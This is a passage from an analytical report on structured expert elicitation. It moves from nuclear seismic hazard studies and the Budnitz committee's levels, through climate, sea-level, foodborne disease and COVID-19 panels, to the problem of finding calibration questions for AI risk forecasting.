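The Commission's next large risk study, NUREG-1150 (1990), covered five plants. Early work for it showed that experts can answer different questions without noticing. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues describe a group that judged what internal pressure would burst the containment building at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The experts divided their probability among five pressures, but each understood the task somewhat differently. A weight of 0.3 on one pressure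 could mean a 30% chance that the building's true breaking point was there, or that 30 out of 100 such accidents would burst the building at that pressure. The group eventually decided that variation between accidents was small and left it out.

Reviewers criticised the use of experts in the 1987 draft, so the Commission repeated the work with a formal procedure, most of whose steps are now standard. Panels of specialists received training in probability, heard the evidence at a first meeting and then had time to do their own analyses. At a second meeting they discussed their findings, and an interviewer elicited each expert's distributions separately. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights.

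In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission jointly asked experts to assess the uncertainties in their models of what happens after a radioactive release. These models contain constants that nobody can observe, such as the two numbers in a formula for how a plume widens as it travels. The analysts therefore asked about measurable quantities, such as the plume's width at several distances, and calculated the constants from the answers. Several panels also answered calibration questions, so the analysts could compare equal weighting with Cooke's classical model.

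### Two answers for the same sites

A seismic hazard analysis estimates the probability per year that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level, usually stated as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Analysts need to know how often earthquakes of each size occur nearby and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the site. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists disagree about what causes them and where they could happen.

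In the 1980s the Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at all 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the industry do its own study. A group of utilities funded one, which the Electric Power Research Institute carried out for 56 of the sites.

Livermore questioned 11 experts on earthquake sources individually, and five others on ground motion. It then calculated the hazard for every pairing of a source expert with a ground-motion expert. The Institute put its source experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

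Both studies appeared in 1989. Livermore's mean hazard was much higher at most sites, but the medians were close. In guidance for its own nuclear sites, the U.S. Department of Energy (1992) said the median curves differed by a factor of 1.2.

A single outlier on a panel can raise the mean far above the median. Suppose four ground-motion experts imply a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damaging shaking, and a fifth implies 1 in 500. The median is still 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 2,100.

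Livermore's panel had an expert like this, known in the documents as AE5. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* records doubts about how he had adapted western US data to the East and how well his model fitted the available eastern measurements. He had the largest effect at rock sites. The Department of Energy's working group decided to base its corrections to the Livermore results on calculations that left him out. According to the department's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), he had by then changed his model.

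The poor fit to eastern data was a good reason to doubt AE5's model. But the working group removed him after seeing how his input affected the result, and nobody had set a rule in advance for when an expert should lose influence. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the group would have scrutinized an expert as closely if his answers had been equally extreme on the low side.

### Asking the same experts again

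In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts with different questions. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994) reports the results, which are the best evidence of how much the handling of experts had mattered.

Seismologists describe the number of earthquakes N at or above magnitude m with a straight line, log N = a − bm. In the 1980s Livermore sent the source experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. But a is the value of the line at magnitude zero, far below the magnitudes that matter for a nuclear plant.

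Suppose an expert's estimates of the logarithm of the rate at magnitude 4 and of the slope b each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two errors are unrelated, the logarithm of the rate at magnitude 7 has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, and the mean rate is 1.3 times the median.

Under the same beliefs, a has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. The beliefs also link a to b, since a steeper line has to start higher to pass through the known rate at magnitude 4. If an analyst ignores this link and draws a and b independently, the standard deviation at magnitude 7 becomes √(0.41² + 0.7²), or about 0.81. The median rate doesn't change, but the mean is now almost six times the median. This makes the mean hazard from large earthquakes more than four times too high, even though the expert made no mistake.

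In the new interviews, Livermore asked the experts directly for the number of earthquakes at magnitude 3.75 and at a magnitude near the top of each expert's range. It sent them graphs of the historical record and of what their earlier answers implied. The experts' preferred values and maximum magnitudes changed little, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. Livermore also brought the ground-motion experts together to hear recent research, then asked each of them how much shaking they expected from particular earthquakes at particular distances.

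The mean probability of shaking above 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new answers about earthquake sources alone reduced it by a factor of about five, and those about ground motion by a factor of one to ten. This brought Livermore's estimates much closer to the Institute's, although differences remained, especially at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil.

The fivefold fall must have come mostly from the way Livermore asked about uncertainty, because the experts kept their maps of earthquake zones and barely changed their best estimates. The ground-motion change is harder to interpret because those experts had also seen new research. The results also do not show that the lower figures are more accurate. Livermore had told the source experts what was wrong with their earlier answers, so they knew which way a correction would go. In addition, no one can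 check the annual probability of a very rare earthquake against a few centuries of records.

### The committee's remedy

The Commission, the Department of Energy and the Institute responded to the dispute by setting up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993, chaired by Robert Budnitz. The committee chose not to determine which study had been right. Nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap, but the committee concluded that such differences usually come from procedure rather than earth science. It found that in earlier studies nobody had been clearly responsible for the combined result, the experts had had too little time to argue face to face, and the weights had been fixed before anyone could see whether they made sense.

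The committee's remedy starts by separating the roles an expert can play. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, as scientists normally do. An evaluator weighs all the competing hypotheses, including any of their own, and judges how credible each is. A resource expert supplies knowledge of a particular data set, such as a map of local faults. One person may play several roles in a project, but should know which one they are playing at a given time. For example, a geologist who has spent ten years defending a theory can present it as a proponent, but must judge it fairly when acting as an evaluator.

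Every study also has an integrator, a person or small team who takes intellectual responsibility for the result. The integrator's work depends on which of four levels the study follows.

| Level | How the integrator learns about competing views | Who evaluates them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts the people who hold those views | The integrator |
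| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | Runs workshops for proponents and a panel of evaluators | The panel, with the integrator combining its judgments |

The committee illustrates the lower levels with a bridge in southern Illinois. At Level 1, the integrator reads earlier hazard studies. At Level 2, the integrator might call a geologist who believes that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, and ask how he dated them. If the bridge is very important and the valley's earthquakes are the main source of doubt, the integrator can hold a Level 3 workshop on them and treat everything else at Level 1. A nuclear plant may justify spending a million dollars or more on a study.

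Only Level 4 uses a panel similar to those in other elicitation protocols. At the lower levels, the integrator judges the evidence, which a facilitator in the Sheffield framework does not do.

### Representing a scientific community

At every level, the result should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if all its members had studied the problem. The centre is roughly the best-supported answer, the body is where most credible answers lie, and the range includes defensible views further from the centre.

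At Level 4, each panellist gives a personal distribution and then one representing the views of the whole scientific community. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues explain that this makes agreement easier, because people who disagree about earthquakes may still agree about how scientific opinion is divided. In one of the committee's workshops, the experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would choose if they could use only one, but gave very similar weights when they could spread them over all the models.

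The question resembles the Sheffield framework's rational impartial observer, and it was partly meant to deal with experts like AE5. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity, which means total destruction, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a 20% weight. If the panel, including the expert, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, the integrator can reduce the weight to 1%. In the five-expert ground-motion example, giving the fifth expert a 1% weight would lower the mean from about 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 8,400.

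Reducing an expert's weight because few others share their view is more justifiable than doing so out of dislike for their answer. But a lone dissenter is sometimes right, and if most seismologists share a false assumption, a study that represents their views perfectly will reproduce it. Under the classical model, the dissenter's weight would instead depend on how accurate their ranges had been on calibration questions, though those questions would need to be relevant to rare eastern earthquakes.

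The committee still prefers equal weights where possible, but thinks they are justified only if the panellists are equally well informed and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Specialists who have read the same papers are never independent, so the integrator tries to give them all the same data, models and arguments. This may make their errors more alike.

A review panel at the National Academies thought the committee's most important message was that choosing experts wisely and facilitating skilfully can improve a hazard study. This is a modest conclusion about a procedure with four levels and several formal roles, but the evidence supports it better than it supports any particular level. The committee itself warned that using many experts doesn't guarantee a more defensible result.

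### A trial at Watts Bar

Livermore tried out the committee's method in the late 1990s on sites that included the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194*, the new study found that shaking of about 0.45g had a mean probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. In Livermore's 1993 results, the level with that probability was about 0.28g.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies* traced the increase to two changes. The new panel had recognised a separate earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee and used a different ground-motion model. For very strong shaking, the new mean probability was about six times the old one, but only about twice as high when both calculations used the same ground-motion model. The Commission describes the earthquake zone as the more important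 change, but Livermore's comparison suggests that the ground-motion model mattered more for the strongest shaking.

The committee had hoped that its method would keep results stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared, but the Watts Bar estimate changed greatly within five years. Some of the change may reflect better science, since identifying a separate zone that earlier experts had not would raise the estimated hazard nearby. The change could at least be explained, whereas the sponsors of the 1989 studies never fully explained the differences in their results. A proper test of stability would have two teams apply the method separately to the same site with the same data.

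Engineers and regulators kept using the method in countries including Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the guidance in 2012 (NUREG-2117) and 2018 (NUREG-2213). Since 2012 the integrator has aimed to represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", and so no longer has to imagine what absent colleagues would think. NUREG-2213 requires independent reviewers to follow every study, whatever its level, from the start and to sign a closing letter. In 1997 the committee had let reviewers of simpler studies wait until near the end, when it is often too late to fix a badly worded question.

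### What official guidance requires

Three other official documents give general advice on elicitation. NUREG-1563 (1996) is the Commission's guidance on elicitation for the disposal of high-level radioactive waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2011 white paper discusses good practice but isn't binding. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance gives the most detail on how to run a panel.

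The guidance documents broadly agree on when to use formal elicitation. Under NUREG-1563, it may be worthwhile if data are not reasonably obtainable, if the uncertainty is large and affects whether a site complies with the rules, or if several models fit the evidence. It is no substitute for data that someone could reasonably collect. The two later documents similarly reserve elicitation for uncertainties that matter to the decision. NUREG-2213 treats the choice as one of degree, with sponsors picking a higher level of study when a regulator needs more assurance, on the theory that more experts and more interaction make the study more likely to capture every defensible view.

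All four favour panels with a range of knowledge and opinion, but they differ on how publicly experts must be linked to their answers. NUREG-1563 calls for experts who are willing to be identified with their judgments and to declare conflicts of interest. The European guidance has analysts name the panel without revealing who gave which answer, as users of the classical model do. NUREG-1563's stricter rule makes more sense for waste disposal, where proposals go to a licensing hearing and opponents can challenge the evidence.

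The documents give less direction on how to combine the answers. NUREG-1563 sets no formula, but the analyst must explain the one used and preserve sharply differing views. The Environmental Protection Agency's paper also leaves the choice open. In an earlier elicitation of deaths from fine airborne particles, the agency had reported its twelve experts' results separately. The European guidance offers three complete protocols: the Sheffield framework, the classical model and a version of Delphi. Only the classical model tests the experts, so an agency can follow any of these documents without learning whether its panel is accurate.

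The guidance documents also agree that the published record should include the questions, the evidence, the choice of experts and the reasoning as well as the final numbers. NUREG-2213 is the most demanding, because it requires a record detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the hazard calculation.

Official rules for AI are much looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models. They may express the estimate in numbers or in words, such as "moderate". The code lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather background information about a risk. It does not require a formal elicitation, and it has no rules on training experts, collecting private estimates, testing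 calibration or combining answers.

The code commits companies to state-of-the-art methods of risk estimation. A regulator could argue that these include structured elicitation, but a company could argue that its own staff's rating is enough.

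## Climate, foodborne disease and pandemics

Climate scientists began using formal elicitation in the 1990s to estimate climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Like the rate of very large earthquakes, climate sensitivity matters greatly to policy, but nobody can measure it directly.

### Climate sensitivity

*Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) reports interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, who each gave a probability distribution. Most of the distributions were wide, overlapped one another and were centred between about 2 °C and 4 °C, but one scientist gave a narrow distribution below 1 °C. The paper shows each distribution separately. In an equally weighted average of all 16, this one scientist would have contributed about 6% probability below 1 °C, and readers might have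 thought that every scientist considered such values possible but unlikely.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face about three scenarios for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Even for a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' medians for warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 °C to 1.8 °C, and some of their interquartile ranges did not overlap. Where two ranges did not overlap, there was a level of warming that one expert thought at least 75% likely to be exceeded and the other thought at most 25% likely to be exceeded.

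Yet all 14 experts named the response of clouds to warming as the main source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Interviewing them individually about their reasons as well as their estimates revealed both the disagreement and its likely cause.

Ten of the 14 also gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. At the time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had a "likely" range of 2 °C to 4.5 °C, which Zickfeld and colleagues interpreted as leaving about a 17% chance of a higher value. In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 °C and 4 °C and gave a "very likely" range of 2 °C to 5 °C. These ranges imply a chance of roughly 5% to 17% that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, so most of the 2010 experts now appear to have overestimated the chance of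 high values. But this compares them with another expert judgment, not with the true value, although the IPCC had more evidence from ancient climates, temperature records and studies of clouds.

The 2010 experts may also have underestimated their field's progress. Most expected 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly, but within 11 years the width of the IPCC's likely range had fallen from 2.5 degrees to 1.5. The comparison is imperfect because the experts were predicting their personal uncertainty, which nobody has measured again.

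Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, question whether probabilities can express what climate experts know. A scientist might prefer betting on a fair coin to betting that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C, and also prefer the coin to betting that it is below 3 °C. This implies that both outcomes have a probability under 50%, which is impossible because one of them must be true. When Millner and colleagues offered climate scientists choices between bets, some chose in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain. Asking such a scientist for one distribution will produce a more precise answer than their knowledge supports.

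### Sea level and the ice sheets

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough water to raise sea level by about 65 metres. Satellites have tracked their mass only since 1992, and computer models represent some of the most important processes badly. In 2010 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall invited 26 specialists to estimate how quickly each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered again in 2012.

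Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, weighted the experts with the classical model using only four calibration questions, and they acknowledge that more would have been better. With four questions, an expert can still have an accuracy score of 0.25 when two of the true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, one above and one below.

The experts' combined median for the rate in 2100 was 5.4 millimetres a year, with a 95% quantile of 17.6. To calculate the total rise between 2010 and 2100, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would increase linearly from 0.9 millimetres a year. They reported a median rise of 29 centimetres and a 95% quantile of 84 centimetres. If they had instead assumed that the increase in the rate grew with the square of the time elapsed, the same expert answers would have given a 95% quantile of only about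 58 centimetres.

Two other climate researchers reanalysed the answers in 2015. They objected that the 13 experts disagreed strongly about the highest plausible rates, and that a few experts with high estimates and large weights had pulled the result upwards. They also showed how much the result depended on the curves fitted to the answers, which needed a lowest possible value that nobody had asked the experts for. Choosing this value so that the curves fitted exactly raised the 95% quantile for the total from 84 to 117 centimetres, and another choice lowered it to 70. When the researchers weighted the experts equally and combined their answers differently, they got 53 centimetres, with a range of 38 to 77 reflecting the experts' disagreement.

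In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that the critics had misunderstood the weights, which came from the calibration questions, not the experts' ratings of themselves. They also described the critics' method as an unorthodox way of averaging quantiles, which had often performed poorly in earlier tests.

The description is only partly fair, because the critics reported the spread of opinion that averaging would discard. But their 53 centimetres is closer to a typical expert's 95% quantile than to that of the whole group's uncertainty, so it is likely to be too low for planning around rare outcomes. The reply is less convincing about the curves. Bamber and colleagues say their software did not require them to choose a minimum, and concede that other curves were possible, but the choice of curve still moved the upper figure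 by tens of centimetres. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* likewise found that projections for Antarctica depended considerably on how analysts interpreted the experts' answers, especially at the extremes.

### The second ice-sheet elicitation

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They brought 22 experts to two-day workshops, 13 in Washington and nine outside London, and asked them 16 calibration questions. They also fixed warming at 2 °C or 5 °C by 2100, so that disagreements about climate sensitivity would not affect the answers about ice.

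The table shows the ice sheets' estimated contribution to sea level by 2100, measured from 2010 in the earlier study and from 2000 in the later one.

| Study | Warming by 2100 | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall | 3.5 °C, the experts' own estimate | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues | 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues | 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Including the expansion of warmer seawater, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land, the median estimate of total sea-level rise with 5 °C of warming was 1.11 metres, and the 95% quantile was 2.38 metres.

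Eight experts, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one, passed the accuracy cut-off of 0.01 and received weight. An optimised cut-off would have left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues used the lower cut-off to keep both workshops represented, which made the 90% range moderately wider. The combination's scores barely changed when the analysts removed any one expert or calibration question.

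In a trial run with nine experts from the earlier study, how the experts were weighted affected the results more than any other step. Equal weighting gave a 95% quantile of 112 centimetres for 3 °C of warming, while performance weighting, which relied on two experts, gave 72. Including the links between the ice sheets' melting, snowfall and flow raised the performance-weighted figure to 79.

For the main study, the experts also estimated how likely one process was to exceed its 95% quantile if another did. Under a Gaussian copula, this link would fade at the extremes. The nine processes formed 36 possible pairs, so the analysts asked about only ten, plus three links between ice sheets. Including these answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

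Some experts misunderstood the questions despite the workshops, so the analysts excluded one person's answers from each panel. They also found during the London workshop that "discharge" was ambiguous. Ice resting on the seabed already displaces some water, so only part of the ice that flows off the land raises the sea, but four of the 22 experts had counted all of it. One of the four had a large weight, and the analysts corrected that person's answers using an ice-sheet model.

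The Washington and London panels gave similar estimates of sea-level rise. This suggests the result did not depend much on which group the organisers consulted, but both groups had read the same research. Bamber and colleagues think recent work on the collapse of tall ice cliffs probably contributed to the high estimates, and scientists were still debating how important that process is. The experts were also more uncertain than the 2012 panel, perhaps because they knew from new research of more ways the ice could behave.

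The IPCC's sixth assessment used the 2019 elicitation only for its "low confidence" sea-level projections, together with a model that included collapsing ice cliffs. Its main projection for very high emissions was a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but it warned, based on the low-confidence projections, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. This lets flood barrier designers plan for the extreme without presenting it as an established probability.

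It will be decades before anyone can check the estimates for 2100, and experts' answers to the calibration questions are only limited evidence that those estimates are sound. One question in the earlier study asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–10. An expert could answer that well and still be wrong about the collapse of part of the Antarctic ice sheet. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* similarly notes that it can be difficult to calibrate experts on phenomena that nobody has observed and that scientists poorly understand.

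### How people catch foodborne diseases

Health agencies often have a fair estimate of how many people a germ makes ill, but not of how those people caught it. *Salmonella* can spread through food, water, animals and other people. Outbreak records help, but they cover large or unusual outbreaks better than ordinary single cases.

The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asked 72 experts to estimate the percentage of cases caused by each possible route. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes 19 panels of six to 15 people, most of them covering a single germ or parasite and one covering lead. Together, the panels covered 14 regions of the world. Before the experts gave their estimates, facilitators telephoned each of them with ten to 12 calibration questions, including one about the rate of *Campylobacter*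 infections that the European Union would report for 2012.

The experts generally attributed more cases to food when a germ lives mainly in animals, and fewer when it lives mainly in people. For many germs, they also thought food mattered more in developed regions than in developing ones, where other routes of infection are also important.

Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, did the same for 33 pathogens in the United States. At a two-day workshop in 2017, 48 experts answered 14 calibration questions and then gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each route. The table shows the average percentage of cases for each route, based on the experts' combined distributions. A dash marks a route that the organisers had ruled out.

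| Germ | Food | Water | Other people | Animals | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* (non-typhoidal) | 66 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| *Campylobacter* | 57 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| *Shigella* | 8 | 4 | 81 | – | 6 |
| *Legionella* | – | 97 | 0 | – | 2 |

If *Salmonella* causes an estimated 100,000 illnesses, based on surveillance, the experts would attribute about 66,000 of them to food. Their 95% range for food's share was 48% to 81%, or 48,000 to 81,000 illnesses, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the 100,000 estimate.

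The shares have to add up to 100%, but experts who judge each route separately may give shares that don't. The analysts drew a random value for each route from its combined distribution, divided each value by the total, and repeated this 5,000 times. If one draw gave 70, 10, 10, 20 and 15, the total would be 125, and the share for food would fall from 70% to 56%. The adjusted shares add up to 100%, but the adjustment can move a share away from the experts' estimates.

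Careful definitions mattered most in the American study. Someone who swallows lake water while swimming and someone who touches mud on the shore belong in different categories, so the organisers trained the experts and tested them with 20 difficult examples. On 17 of these, more than three quarters of the experts chose the right main route. The experts also corrected the organisers, who had ruled out person-to-person spread for *Legionella*. When the organisers restored the option, the experts gave it a share of about 0%, so the result was practically unchanged but now reflected the experts' own judgment.

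The question about *Pseudomonas*, a group of bacteria that causes several kinds of infection, turned out to be too broad, so the organisers went back to the experts and asked about three illnesses separately. The experts attributed 81% of the ear infections to water, but 51% of the pneumonia and 22% of the blood infections, so a single figure would have been a poor guide to preventing any of them.

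Beshearse and colleagues had two reviewers check whether food and water specialists attributed more illness to their own field, and the reviewers found no such split. This makes professional bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the estimated shares are right. The calibration questions, on topics such as disease surveillance and eating habits, had known answers, but nobody has an authoritative figure for the share of *Salmonella* cases that come from animals.

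Researchers could check some of the estimates by experiment. *Public health risks associated with food‐borne parasites* names intervention studies as the main alternative to elicitation for dividing illness among these routes. If researchers gave some households clean water and illness fell by 30%, water would account for at least about 30% of the cases in similar households, assuming the treatment had no other effect. Running such a trial for every germ, route and region would be impractical, and neither of these elicitations included one.

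Health agencies have continued to use structured expert judgment. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022) applied it to three African countries in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, and the WHO used it again when it updated its global estimates for 2000–21. Repeated use shows that agencies find the estimates helpful, but it is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

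### Forecasts of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to check experts' forecasts within months. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast four measures of the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Each person gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The researchers reported the results in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021).

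The experts were more accurate than the public, even when compared only with members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. But the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic. Their 75% ranges should have contained an average of three of the four true values, but contained 1.8.

Asking for ranges was the most useful part of the design, because best estimates alone would have shown that the experts were wrong but not that they were overconfident. Forecasts from 140 people on four questions are weaker evidence of overconfidence than that many independent forecasts would be, because a large second wave late in the year could make almost all of them too low at once. The forecasts also depended on when governments would impose restrictions and whether people would obey them, which experts could not predict from knowledge of the virus alone.

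This survey had no facilitated discussion and did not weight experts by their answers to calibration questions. It therefore shows that experts' unaided ranges were too narrow in this case, but not whether the Sheffield framework, IDEA or the classical model would have widened them enough.

### Conditions that made elicitation workable

The ice-sheet and food studies asked about physical amounts and shares of cases, which are measurable in principle, so the organisers had a way to settle misunderstandings. For example, when experts disagreed about what "discharge" meant, the analysts could work out which definition corresponded to sea-level rise and correct the answers.

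Partial data also left the experts less to judge. The food panels judged only how to divide the cases, not how many people fell ill. In the 2019 study, the organisers fixed the amount of warming, so the ice specialists did not have to forecast emissions or global temperatures. An analyst can later replace the case count or temperature scenario without asking the experts to start again.

Both fields also had regularly published measurements, such as glacier surveys and disease reports, that could supply calibration questions. The analysts used these questions to find large differences in accuracy between experts, even though the target questions had no known answers. The interviews by Morgan and Keith and by Zickfeld and colleagues had no calibration questions, so readers could see that the experts disagreed about climate sensitivity but had little basis for deciding whom to believe.

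The COVID-19 forecasts also concerned measurable quantities, and the experts had early data and published death counts to work from. They were still overconfident. Under these conditions, an analyst can ask clear questions and detect poor judgment, but still has to test the experts against the reference values before relying on their ranges.

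## Finding calibration questions for AI

Many numbers about AI, such as test scores, company revenues and data-centre capacity, could supply calibration questions. But most measure something quite different from the risks that clients ask about.

A calibration question has to come from the experts' field and have an answer that the analyst knows, or soon will, and the experts don't. The usual source is official data not yet published, according to TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, part of a course on the classical model. Hanea and colleagues add that calibration questions should have the same format as the target questions and require the same kind of thinking, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They acknowledge that researchers know little about what makes a good calibration question.

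Analysts usually need specialists to help write calibration questions, and those specialists can't then answer them. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, two international experts helped write 15 questions and so could not join the panel. Losing panellists this way is a bigger problem in AI, where suitable ones are already scarce.

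### Three sample questions

Suppose a panel has to estimate how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do in 2030. An analyst might start with an unpublished score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models:

*What percentage of 100 unpublished hacking tasks will the best publicly available model solve, with one attempt at each, on 1 December 2026?*

The evaluator can produce an exact answer within days, but the question tests whether experts understand AI models. The damage also depends on what criminals choose to do and how well companies defend themselves, so an expert on criminal gangs might do badly on this question and still give the best estimate of the damage.

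Revenue is a better guide to how widely people use AI:

*What will OpenAI's revenue be in December 2026, in billions of US dollars?*

Some panellists may work for the company a question asks about and know the answer, while the analyst may never learn it if the company doesn't publish the figure. Small choices in the background information also affect the answers. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this was several months old, and the latest figure was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion using the old figure and $19.2 billion using the latest one. Both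 are far below $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the error.

An incident count is closest to the target question:

*How many cyberattacks on American hospitals between January and March 2027 will a named public register list as AI-assisted by 30 June 2027?*

The weakness here is the count, because hospitals may not report attacks and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. An expert could correctly predict that such attacks will double and still be scored wrong because most of them are missing from the register.

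Compute and cost figures have a similar problem, because the published value is often an estimate. For example, the International Energy Agency estimates that the world's largest data centres had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. If that is too low, an analyst who treats it as the truth will penalise experts whose answers were more accurate.

Companies can also change or drop a measure before the outcome is known. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework that April, so the question was never resolved.

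### How quickly the questions go stale

In July 2025, the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43. But these changes explain at most a small part of the rise.

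In mid-2025, informed people could disagree about whether the next year's best score would be 20% or 80%, so a question about it could separate good forecasters from poor ones. Forecasters now know that the best score is close to 100%, so the question can no longer do this. The food panels' organisers could ask about the *Campylobacter* rate again in a later year, but an analyst working on AI has to write new questions for almost every panel.

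The information given with a question can change while experts are still answering it. The 2025 survey first listed the best FrontierMath score as 2%, then as 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The organisers updated such figures several weeks after the survey opened, so people who answered early had worse information than those who answered late. An analyst who wants to compare experts fairly should collect all their answers within a few days.

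Adding more benchmarks helps less than adding independent questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If AI improves faster than expected, an expert may therefore be wrong about all five for the same reason. By Calleo's formula for related questions, if the surprises on every pair of benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.5, no number of benchmarks is worth more than about seven independent questions.

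### Using less relevant questions

An analyst who can't find good questions about AI might use easier ones from other fields. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested what happens when many of the calibration questions come from outside the experts' field. They used the classical model to set performance weights, then compared these with equal weights on held-out questions.

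Performance weighting had the better combined score because it gave narrower distributions. It was not more statistically accurate, and it did about equally well whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant questions.

Hemming and colleagues still recommend weighting experts equally when no relevant questions are available, rather than using irrelevant ones. They found that experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different subjects, and that when irrelevant questions were used to set the weights, results on those questions were a poor guide to results on new ones. An analyst would therefore have little way of telling whether the narrower distributions were justified.

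The advice applies to many AI panels. If a panel is assessing the risk of humans losing control of AI, a question about next month's benchmark scores is in the right field but may be almost as unrelated to that risk as a question about the weather. The analyst could still ask such questions and publish the experts' scores to show readers who is badly overconfident, while giving every expert the same weight.

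### The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also answered short-range questions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions.

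| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which would count very heavily against their forecasts if the questions were independent. But all four outcomes could follow from one development, faster progress in language models, so they are closer to one bad miss than to four.

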